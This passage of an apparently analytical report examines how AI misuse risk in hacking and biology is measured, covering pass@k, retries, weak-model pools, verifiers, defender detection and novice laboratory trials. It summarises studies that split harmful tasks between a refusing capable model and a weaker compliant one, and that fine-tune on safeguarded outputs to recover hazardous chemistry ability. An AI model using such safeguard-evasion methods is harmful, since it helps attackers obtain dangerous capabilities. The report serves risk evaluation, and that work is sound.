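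Runs of the same model differ a lot when the task is to search. PentesterLab (2026), a training company for security testers, reports that the company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. For most of the models, the three runs together found substantially more flaws than a single run. In *Beyond Fable*, the consultancy SRLabs had four models review two codebases, and all four reported only two of 53 categories of flaw. But SRLabs counted categories without confirming every flaw, and one model reviewed only one codebase, which by itself lowers the overlap.

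When each finding is strictly checked, two models' findings can overlap completely. Xiao and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recent smart contracts that had no known flaws, with one attempt per contract. Each model found two that it could exploit for money, and they were the same two. The overlap was only partial when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects. They confirmed seven previously unknown flaws found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5, including four found by both. GPT-4.1 therefore added three flaws to GPT-5's total but missed 18 that GPT-5 found.

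### Being shown a flaw and searching for one

The longest argument about weak models began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described flaws it had found in widely used software, some of them decades old. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, tested whether small, cheap models could detect the same flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he gave eight of them the faulty function from FreeBSD, an operating system, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). A second flaw, in the related system OpenBSD, was much harder, and only one of the eight explained it completely.

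Fort concluded that much of the ability to analyse flaws was already widely available. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the small models were given very detailed context, including which code to examine and hints about what to look for. Mythos had to find the relevant function in a whole operating system. Fort acknowledges this difference but argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow down the code in much the same way.

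The FreeBSD result weakened further when Fort gave six of the models the corrected version of the function, three times each. Three models labelled it vulnerable every time, and only one labelled it safe every time. A model that reports a flaw whether or not there is one will pass any test that contains only faulty code, but someone using it to search thousands of functions would have thousands of false alarms to check.

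Models did worse in tests that gave them fewer hints. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, tested models on nine flaws that Mythos had found. Several models could identify each flaw when the tester pointed straight at it. When they knew only which file to examine and had one run each, the best complete results were four out of nine. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 was among the models that reached four. It got some extra attempts because its software kept crashing, and in one of these it found a hard flaw that only Claude Opus had found before. This is a single case, but it is consistent with small models having a low but nonzero chance of finding such flaws.

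Results on the OpenBSD flaw depend heavily on the setup. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, each searched the whole file eight times with a simple prompt, and none of the 40 attempts gave a completely correct answer. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus 4.6 found the same flaw in all three runs of a test by another security company, Vidoc, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Either test alone would give a misleading idea of what Opus 4.6 can do.

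Fort then tried a real search in *System Over Model*, using a simple program that sends every file of a codebase to a cheap model separately and asks the model to review its own findings. On the 1,653-line file with the known FreeBSD flaw, all six models tested found it at least once in three runs, and two found it every time. Fort next ran OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.4 model over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and the other tests cost less than $100 in total.

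The FreeBSD scan yielded hundreds of suspected flaws. Fort examined the 30 to 40 that the program rated highest, with help from AI coding assistants. Several were real, including a memory error that seems to have been in the code for about 26 years, though its severity was still unclear. This is good evidence that a weak model can search for flaws as long as someone or something more capable checks its highest-rated findings. It doesn't show that the weak model would have found everything Mythos did. Fort also tested the program on flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The program reliably detected only a handful, and some of the others weren't detected by any model.

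Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* considers finding flaws and exploiting them separately, which resolves much of the apparent conflict in the evidence. Fort's results concern finding flaws, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench start from a known flaw. When Fort described the main obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, none of the small models found the solution Mythos had used. Several suggested other approaches that looked plausible, but Fort did not build them, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

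### How many weak attempts equal one strong attempt

For a single task, the number of attempts a weak system needs follows from the two systems' chances of success. If the strong system succeeds with probability s in one attempt and the weak one with probability w, the weak one needs

k = log(1 − s) / log(1 − w)

independent attempts to have the same chance of at least one success. To match a strong system that succeeds 80% of the time, a weak system with a 10% chance per attempt needs about 16 attempts. With a 1% chance it needs about 160, and with 0.1% about 1,600.

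Whether retrying a weaker model is worthwhile then depends on price. In CWE-bench, one attempt by Opus 5.5 cost as much as 46 by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If Opus had an 80% chance of solving a task in one attempt, DeepSeek could match that for the same money if it had at least about a 3.4% chance per attempt. In ExploitGym, one attempt by GPT-5.5 cost only about 1.4 times as much as one by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 would have needed nearly the same chance of success per attempt to be worth retrying. Actors who cannot get the stronger model at any price are limited instead by how many attempts they can afford and check.

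Studies have not yet measured how often weak systems succeed on the tasks that so far only strong ones have solved. In ExploitGym, Mythos solved 103 tasks that none of the five weaker systems solved, but those systems attempted each task only once. Giving GPT-5.4 a hundred attempts at each of the 103 tasks would begin to answer the question, but would cost about $262,000 at the study's prices.

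## Actors who learn between attempts or combine systems

Pass@k and union coverage both count runs that have no effect on one another. But real actors can study a failed attempt and change something before the next one, or pass one system's work to another. So neither measure is an upper limit on what an actor could do with the same systems and number of runs.

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving a task on its first attempt. Five independent attempts give a 23% chance of at least one success. If the actor learns enough from each failure to add five percentage points to the next attempt's chance, five attempts give 56%. But learning can also backfire. If a wrong conclusion from the first failure cuts the chance to 2% for the other four attempts, the total falls to 12%. In general, if pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least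 one success is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ).

The usual formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is the special case in which the chance never changes.

### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an actor could improve an agent without outside help. The researchers, from Princeton and two other institutions, used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from late 2024. They assumed the actor had no stronger model or expert advice, only the agent, a way to check flags, and eight hours on an H100 data-centre chip, costing under $36.

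This actor can retry, allow more steps per attempt, revise the prompt after each failure, train the model on its own successes, or have the model redesign the agent's workflow. Wei and colleagues tested retries and extra steps on three sets of capture-the-flag puzzles. They tested the other three methods only on InterCode CTF, a set from a competition for high-school students. They dropped ten faulty puzzles from that set, then used 54 for development and 36 for the final test.

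The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in one attempt. Wei and colleagues raised this to at least 81% within the budget, a relative increase of more than 40%. Their failure counts roughly indicate how much each change contributed.

| Change to the agent | Attempts per puzzle | Average puzzles solved, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 19.8 |
| 30 steps per attempt instead of 20 | 1 | 20.9 |
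| Trained on its own successes (5 passes) | 1 | 19.2 |
| Workflow redesigned twice | 1 | 22.8 |
| None | 10 | 29.0 |
| Prompt revised after each failure | 10 | 29.3 |

Most of the reported gain of "more than 40%" came from trying again. Ten plain attempts already solve 81% of the puzzles, so the figure mainly compares success within several attempts with success in one. It also applies only to the easiest of the three puzzle sets. The agent solved between two and three of the 40 Cybench puzzles per run, and between six and seven of the 200 NYU CTF puzzles.

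### Revising the prompt

The model revised the prompt by reading the record of its latest failure and writing a short note on what to avoid and what to try next. After five attempts, agents with revised prompts had 8.0 puzzles left to solve, compared with 8.9 for plain retries. After ten, the figures were 6.7 and 7.0. Revising the prompt probably helped because an unchanged agent can make the same mistake every time, while the note steers the next attempt away from it.

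Wei and colleagues rank prompt revision as the most dangerous of the five changes under their budget, but the failure counts only weakly support this. The budget covers 33 plain attempts but only 15 with revision, and the tenth plain attempt still solved another 0.3 puzzles on average. One or two more plain attempts would probably have closed the gap between the two.

The usual method of estimating pass@k, from Chen and colleagues, also fails when actors revise their prompts, because it works only if the attempts are interchangeable. With revised prompts, the ninth attempt depends on notes from the eight failures before it, so no actor could make only the second, sixth and ninth attempts. Wei and colleagues instead counted a puzzle as solved within k attempts if a chain of revisions had succeeded by then. Each chain gives only one yes-or-no result for each k, so a precise estimate takes many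 complete chains. Twenty chains of up to ten attempts could need 200 runs per task.

### Training on successes

To test self-training, Wei and colleagues had the agent attempt the development puzzles once, then trained the model on its 33 successes. After ten passes through this data, pass@1 was higher on the development puzzles, but pass@k at large k was lower on both the development and test puzzles. A model that learns only from its own successes tends to repeat the approaches that worked, so its attempts become less varied. On the test puzzles, the agent became twice as likely to get stuck repeating one command. The training could therefore help an actor who gets one attempt but hinder one who gets many.

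It is unclear whether the training helped on new puzzles. In the main results, five passes improved the test score at every k, but the failure counts in the table show no improvement. Training also used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, leaving enough for about three more attempts. That is a poor use of GPU time for an actor who can retry freely, but it may be worthwhile against a target that the actor cannot reset, because the actor can train before the attack.

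### Larger changes with newer models

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication with newer models, found a much larger benefit from learning. It tested four open models, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on hacking puzzles, simulated break-ins and known flaws in real software. An unchanged agent's success rate, averaged over the models and tests, rose by only 1.4 percentage points between four and 16 attempts per task, to about 29%. A system that could rewrite its own scaffold after failures solved about 43% with at most 16 runs per task.

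The models could solve nearly 50% more tasks once the scaffold could change, so an evaluator who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that they had reached their limit.

The comparison matches the number of runs but not the amount of computing, since diagnosing failures and rewriting the scaffold takes extra. Learning from failures did not always help. Fan and colleagues also tested ACE, an existing method in which an agent builds up written lessons from experience. It scored below 16 plain attempts in ten of the 16 combinations of model and test. That comparison may be unfair to ACE, because its scores seem to count success within four attempts, but it also scored below four plain attempts in nine combinations.

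Research outside cybersecurity also suggests that evaluators can't assume an actor who learns between attempts is always more dangerous than one who starts over. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), which gives agents a limited number of trials, agents that reread notes on their failures had an early advantage that did not necessarily last. Agents without notes rose from 36% to 50% over repeated trials, and fresh attempts solved some questions that the note-readers missed. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that earlier work has not shown that off-the-shelf models do better by building on previous answers than by starting afresh, because the models often repeat themselves instead of exploring.

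### Models that are safe only separately

Passing work between models can make a bigger difference than retrying. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that two models can complete harmful tasks together even when each looks safe in separate tests. They paired a highly capable model that refused harmful requests with a much less capable one that rarely refused. Many harmful tasks combine difficult work that is harmless in itself with a harmful part that is fairly easy. The capable model can do the difficult work and the weak model the harmful part, so the capable model never produces anything harmful.

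| Task | Capable model alone | Weak model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | 0% | 2% | 43% |
| Malicious scripts | 2% | 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images of unusual scenes | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The capable model was Claude 3 Opus for the first two tasks and the image generator DALL-E 3 for the third. Union coverage would have missed most of the risk. For the flawed code, it would have been at most 2%, because the capable model never succeeded alone and the weak one succeeded 2% of the time.

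The researchers also tested whether splitting the task was enough without a second model. When one model did all the parts of the flawed-code task, Claude 3 Opus still scored 0% and the weak model, Llama 2 70B, scored 3%, so the gain came from combining the two. The size of the gain depended heavily on which weak model was used. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus, a doubling, compared with a twentyfold increase for Llama 2 70B.

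The exact rates are less certain than the pattern, because Claude 3 Opus wrote the coding and hacking tasks, GPT-4 judged the answers, and no one tested the scripts on real targets. Jones and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they tried only simple ways of combining models.

When used alone, the capable models failed mostly because they refused, so the experiment challenges safety claims based on refusals more than those based on inability. Evaluators who test a model with its refusals switched off may see the ability that someone could combine with a weaker model. Jones and colleagues did not test whether a combination of models could do more than the capable model could with its refusals switched off.

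### Harder tests of split-up tasks

To measure what the capable model contributes, evaluators need tasks that the weak model can't do alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that existing test sets were too easy for this because fairly weak models could solve them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives split-up tasks their own category, defined as sets of requests that are harmful together but not separately.

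Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested two models separately and together on 12 hard Cybench puzzles, with three runs per puzzle. The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none, and the stronger GPT-5.2 succeeded in 44% of runs. Together they succeeded in 64% when the division of work adapted to the results so far, but in 28% when it was fixed in advance. So a pair can beat the stronger model on tasks that model is willing to attempt, but a bad division of work can make the pair do worse than the stronger model alone. With 36 runs per setup, the difference between 44% and 64% is only seven successes, so its size is uncertain.

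Actors can also combine models by training one on another's outputs. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in hazardous chemistry, training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

### Can shared notes beat the union?

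Several systems that work on the same task and read each other's findings might solve tasks that none of them solves alone. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one model, alias2-mini, in four scaffolds on 33 Cybench puzzles.

| Setup | Puzzles solved, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
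| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Union of the four separate runs | 17 | $8,841 |
| All four at once, no communication | 17 | $7,322 |
| All four at once, shared notes | 19 | $5,480 |

In the last two setups, all four scaffolds started together and stopped as soon as one found the flag. The setup with shared notes solved two more puzzles than the union and cost less. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best scaffold is a combination of different ones.

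The evidence for this is weak. Each setup ran once per puzzle, and two results changed between the separate runs and the race without communication, although the scaffolds were the same. A difference of two puzzles could easily be chance. The researchers list five puzzles that the note-sharing team solved and the silent one did not, but the CAI scaffold, which never read or wrote a note, won three of them. The list can't be fully right, because five gains and the one loss they report would bring the total to 21 instead of 19. All but one of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the system.

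Even the four scaffolds' combined lead over a single scaffold may come mostly from extra attempts. In an earlier test with different time and cost limits, the same model solved 16 of these puzzles within three attempts, one fewer than the four scaffolds solved between them. Evaluators would need to run the silent and note-sharing teams several times each to find out whether notes help.

### Teams of agents

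A larger experiment gives better evidence that sharing can help. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of ten that shared a forum. All the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, and worked for 12 hours. About 100 single agents and ten teams attempted each of the 12 tasks, which ranged from formal mathematics to exploiting a flaw in a web browser. On eight tasks, an average team scored higher than the best of ten agents working separately. Having ten chances at a lucky run can't explain that result, so the agents must have gained from what they shared.

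These tasks give a score instead of a simple pass or fail, so the equivalent of pass@k is the expected best score. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N runs is

μ + σ × a,

where a is about 1.5 for ten runs and 2.5 for a hundred. On the browser task, scored from 0 to 16, single agents averaged 3.75 with a standard deviation of 0.75. Teams averaged 5.40 with a standard deviation of 0.92. The formula predicts a best score of about 5.6 from 100 separate agents and 6.8 from ten teams of ten. The teams have a tenth as many chances, but their higher average more than makes up for it. The measured advantage was 17%, slightly below the predicted 21%.

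On ten of the 12 tasks, the best of ten teams (100 agents in total) outscored the best of 100 agents working separately. Ten small teams also scored 8% to 30% higher than one team of 100 on each of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, because a single team gets only one chance at an unusually good result. Giving a team a manager to assign the work also lowered its scores.

At equal cost, teams of the small model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on four of eight tasks. Comparisons based on separate attempts may therefore underestimate what a pool of weak systems could do. However, the best browser score was around 7 out of 16, which is far from a complete exploit.

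### Paying outsiders to find better setups

An evaluator can only combine or improve the setups it thinks of. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes an attempt to open this work to others. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions in March 2025, with $7,500 in prizes.

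For the first competition, Palisade used one of its own agents to set the difficulty of the 20 puzzles, expecting AI to solve about half of them. Four of the seven agents that entered solved 19 each. Palisade could have learned that its expectation was too low without outside entrants, since one of the four was its own adaptation of Claude Code. The agent it had used to set the difficulty solved 14.

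The second competition, which had 62 puzzles, is a better example of the value of outside help. The best agent solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two, or at most ten between them. About two-thirds of the puzzles required contact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its Claude Code setup for that. A team relying only on its own agents could have mistaken this gap in its software for a limit of the models.

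The winning agent ran on CAI, the same framework used by the scaffold that came last of four in the 2026 study. The agent's developers had spent about 500 hours on their entry, but another entrant reached 19 of 20 in the first competition after 17 hours. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because the models and rules differed between the competition and the later study. But they show that it's risky to drop a scaffold from a pool because it did badly in one test.

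A better setup can change a score considerably. Petrov and Volkov cite InterCode CTF, the benchmark Wei and colleagues later used, on which GPT-4o's success rate rose from a reported 40% to 92% after five weeks of work on the agent. However, a prize doesn't guarantee that the best people will take part. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though one it had not approached did enter. An actor with a strong motive might put in effort that a $7,500 prize could not attract.

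## When further attempts help an attacker and when they do not

Pass@k and union coverage describe a real threat only if the attacker can recognise a successful attempt, start again after a failed one, and survive the failures. Most hacking benchmarks meet all three conditions by design, because a flag confirms success, the target resets after every run, and nobody is defending it. Outside a benchmark, any of these conditions can fail, and pass@k may then greatly overstate what the attacker could do.

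### Having a correct answer and picking it out

Suppose 1% of a system's attempts are correct, and the actor's verifier accepts all of those but also accepts 2% of the incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts the 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 incorrect ones. So only about a third of the accepted attempts are correct, even though the verifier classifies 98% of all attempts correctly.

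Making more attempts doesn't change that share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for an actor who makes k attempts and uses one of the accepted ones at random. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then the verifier accepts any given attempt with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The chance of ending up with a correct attempt is

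(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

| Attempts (k) | At least one is correct (pass@k) | The chosen one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |

The verifier's mistakes hardly matter with ten attempts, because there are few failures for it to wrongly accept. With a thousand attempts, those mistakes account for nearly all of the gap between pass@k and the actor's actual success rate.

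The limit of 34% applies to someone who can use only one result. An actor who can test accepted attempts one after another needs about three tests on average to find a correct one, and eight for a 95% chance of finding one. Without the verifier, the same 95% chance would take 299 tests. So even an unreliable check can help an actor a lot when the final test is expensive, provided the check's mistakes are independent of one another.

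Real verifiers can do much worse than in this example. Iyengar used the recorded attempts from *Large Language Monkeys* on 128 mathematics problems. For 98% of the problems, at least one attempt by a small Llama model was correct, but choosing the model's most common answer solved only about 43%. This method fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Verifiers also reject some correct attempts, which matters most to an actor who has only one attempt. On a set of software repairs, an agent's first attempt was right 32.5% of the time. When Iyengar discarded every attempt that a language model rated below 50%, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because no second attempt could replace a good repair that the model had rejected. With four or more attempts, a fairly strict check was the better choice.

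### Weaker models and imperfect tests

The earlier calculation of how many weak attempts equal one strong attempt assumed a perfect verifier. With an imperfect one, there may be no such number. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs for standard coding problems. They used each problem's original tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which accepted programs worked.

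The weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. For some models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. No amount of retrying would let those models match GPT-4o's single attempt, because it doesn't make an accepted program more reliable.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are worth making when mistakes are penalized. They gave one point for a correct program and deducted points for a faulty one that passed the tests. With a four-point deduction, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be faulty.

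How far this applies to misuse depends on what the actor loses by acting on a wrong result. The actor loses a few minutes if a faulty exploit fails on a private copy, but defenders may notice if it fails on a live network.

Iyengar repeated the coding comparison and found that stronger models' mistakes pass the tests more often. The tests accepted 1.5% of the faulty programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the original comparison, because strong models write far fewer faulty programs. As an invented example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its mistakes, about 3% of its accepted programs are faulty. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its mistakes, the figure is about 12%. Evaluators can't assume that a verifier's error rate stays the same when the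 model changes.

Asking for more verdicts on an answer helps only if the verifiers make different mistakes. Iyengar had eight language models judge about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On difficult science questions, however, the same change cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and added up to 4.8 percentage points to the final success rate.

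Wei and colleagues treat the verifiers in cybersecurity as perfect, since an attacker who gains access or recovers a secret can see that the attack worked. That assumption is reasonable for capturing a flag or running an exploit, but less so for finding unknown flaws. Echo's 446 findings fell to 121 after the company removed duplicates and false alarms.

### Practice copies and live targets

Wei and colleagues also distinguish between non-stateful and stateful environments. A non-stateful environment can be reset or exists in many identical copies, like a program on the actor's own computer. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier actions. Their example is a login page that locks an account after several failures, so whoever tries next starts from a worse position.

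In this model, an actor in a non-stateful environment can make as many attempts (k) as the budget allows. In a stateful environment, k equals 1 because a second attempt would no longer be a fresh run of the same task, so the actor has to improve the system elsewhere and then attack once.

Setting k to exactly 1 is a simplification, because some failures leave the target almost unchanged and the actor learns something useful from others. The general formula for attempts with changing chances of success covers both cases, but an evaluator can estimate those chances only by testing on a target that doesn't reset between attempts.

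Many attacks involve both kinds of environment. An actor might build an exploit on a private copy of some software and then use it once on the real target. If each attempt at building it succeeds with probability p, and a finished exploit works on the real target with probability q, the overall chance is

(1 − (1 − p)^k) × q.

If each attempt to build an exploit has a 10% chance of success (p), and a working exploit has a 50% chance of succeeding in the one real attack (q), the overall chance is 5% with one attempt to build it and 48% with thirty. Further attempts can't raise it above 50%. Wei and colleagues note that an actor may be able to study a live target and build a copy to practise on, which could raise q. A more accurate copy would make the limit of one real attack matter less.

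### When failures alert the defenders

Suppose an attempt on a live network succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the actor out for good. The actor gets a second attempt only if the first one fails unnoticed, which has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d). A third attempt has probability r², and so on. The chance of succeeding within k attempts, before the defenders step in, is

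p + pr + pr² + … + pr^(k−1) = p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r).

As k increases, this approaches p / (p + d − pd). The table shows the results for a system with a 5% chance of success per attempt.

| Attempts allowed | No detection | d = 2% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 55% | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 34% | 10% |

If one failure in ten alerts the defenders, a hundred attempts give an attacker little more chance of success than twenty. The formula has the same form as the one for imperfect verifiers, because a detected failure and a failure mistaken for a success both end the search before the attacker has succeeded.

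Detection hurts weak systems much more than strong ones. Without it, a system with a 1% chance of success per attempt needs 69 attempts to match one attempt by a system with a 50% chance. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being detected and ending the attack, the weak system's overall chance of success can't exceed 9%, however many attempts it makes, while the strong system's can reach 91%. A pool of cheap models that rivals the best model on a private copy of the target could therefore do much worse than that model on a defended network.

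This calculation treats d as constant, but later attempts would be even riskier if defenders became more watchful after the first odd event. The calculation also covers only one target, but a gang that loses access to one company can move on to the next.

Evaluators have started to measure detection by adding active defenders to simulated networks. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), for example, records the time between an attacking agent's first observable action and the defending agent's first sign of it. In one scenario of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and had contained it by minute 48. The benefit depended on how well the defender acted, and having one wasn't enough by itself.

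Detection times like these can be converted into a value for d. If detection took 32 minutes on average, was equally likely at any moment, and each attempt lasted ten minutes, d would be about 27%. A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt would then have at most about a 16% chance of succeeding overall, however many attempts it made. Repeated runs with a defender could establish the average, which one scenario can't, and would show how many attempts an intruder gets before being detected.

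### Plans with several steps

When a step in a long plan fails, the actor can repeat the whole plan or only that step. For example, a plan might have five steps that each succeed half the time.

| Approach | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| One run | 3% |
| Five complete runs | 15% |
| Up to five tries at each step, with a check after every try | 85% |

If each of m steps has a chance q of success, k complete runs give a success rate of 1 − (1 − q^m)^k, while up to k tries at each step, with each try checked, give (1 − (1 − q)^k)^m. Checking each step also takes fewer tries at individual steps, about nine on average, compared with about 23 for five complete runs checked only at the end.

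The gain depends on the actor being able to check each step and retry from the point just before it. If the check wrongly accepts 20% of failed tries, the 85% chance of success falls to 38%, because an unnoticed mistake at any step ruins the plan. If the actor can check only the final result, five tries give no more than the 15% chance, and the chance is lower still if a failed step alerts the defenders.

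An evaluation that runs a long attack from start to finish ten times may greatly underestimate an actor who can save progress. Testing each step separately and assuming the actor can check each result perfectly can overestimate the risk.

### Slower checks in biology

A hacker can often check an exploit in seconds by running it. In biology, a check may take days or weeks, use up materials and require someone who can interpret the result. An actor who could test an exploit a thousand times may manage only a handful of biology experiments in the same period.

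People disagree about how much skill the checking takes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue that people overrate inexperience as a protection against biological misuse. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks and learn to spot common failures within weeks to months. Learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes takes years, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require that skill.

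If they are right, a persistent beginner gradually acquires a better verifier, and later attempts are worth more than early ones. But noticing a failure is easier than finding its cause. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who had produced something in the DNA-assembly task could have it analysed within 24 hours. The analysis could show that the product was wrong, but not which of their decisions had caused the fault.

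The same task also shows that people can have the right answer without choosing it. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several options, including the correct ones. So 93% had requested the correct materials, but only 55% were using them in their last attempt.

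Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on work may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 16% for the whole AI group. If better advice had led all 60 to the right materials and method, and they had been equally good at the practical work, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. Bad advice was therefore a large part of the obstacle, although the assumption of equal skill is optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

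### Laboratory trials with novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the research non-profit Active Site, is the largest public one of its kind. Participants in its AI group used the leading models of mid-2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
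| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus | 5% | 7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the AI group was significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (80% against 63%). The AI group as a whole also grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

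Active Site says the rate for the whole sequence is low because the chances of success at each task multiply. But multiplying the three rates in the table gives about 2% with AI and 1% without, well below the actual 5% and 7%. The tasks weren't independent, because participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, and some people probably did well at everything. As with tasks of uneven difficulty, the average can be low even when a few people have a much higher chance of success.

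Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished the sequence. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%.

Studies that stop at written plans can be larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and compares a new model with internet access. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams. But the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based problems contrasts with the results in the laboratory, which suggests that a convincing plan may still fail in practice.

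The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points to a larger effect. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for one difficult virology procedure, and AISI tested feasibility in a real laboratory. However, this finding is only about writing the plan, while Active Site's participants also had to carry theirs out.

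The result of a very small trial can depend on a single person. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used the company's Beam model to plan a virus reconstruction with novices who used an existing model, Kimi K3. One participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, so the group's average is nearly useless for comparing the models. The average is also the wrong figure for anyone worried about the most capable novice. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

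### One campaign per person

The 5% success rate in the Active Site trial already includes retries within each person's single eight-week campaign. In effect, the trial measured pass@1, counting each campaign as one attempt.

We can't infer much from the trial's 5.2% success rate about what one person could achieve in ten campaigns. If everyone has the same 5.2% chance each time, ten independent campaigns give a 41% chance of at least one success. If 5.2% of people always succeed and the rest never do, ten campaigns are no better than one. The trial can't distinguish between these cases because nobody started again from the beginning. A real person would also learn and get access to better models during the 80 weeks that ten campaigns take, so their chance of success could be higher than 41%.

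The result is more informative about many people who each try once. With twenty novices like those in the AI group, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66% in either case. But this is the chance of completing the trial's tasks, not of making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, worked on a low-risk virus, and didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

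Participants also worked under restrictions that a real attacker might not face, such as a ban on studying outside the sessions. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. A gain in a trial also does not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future version of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

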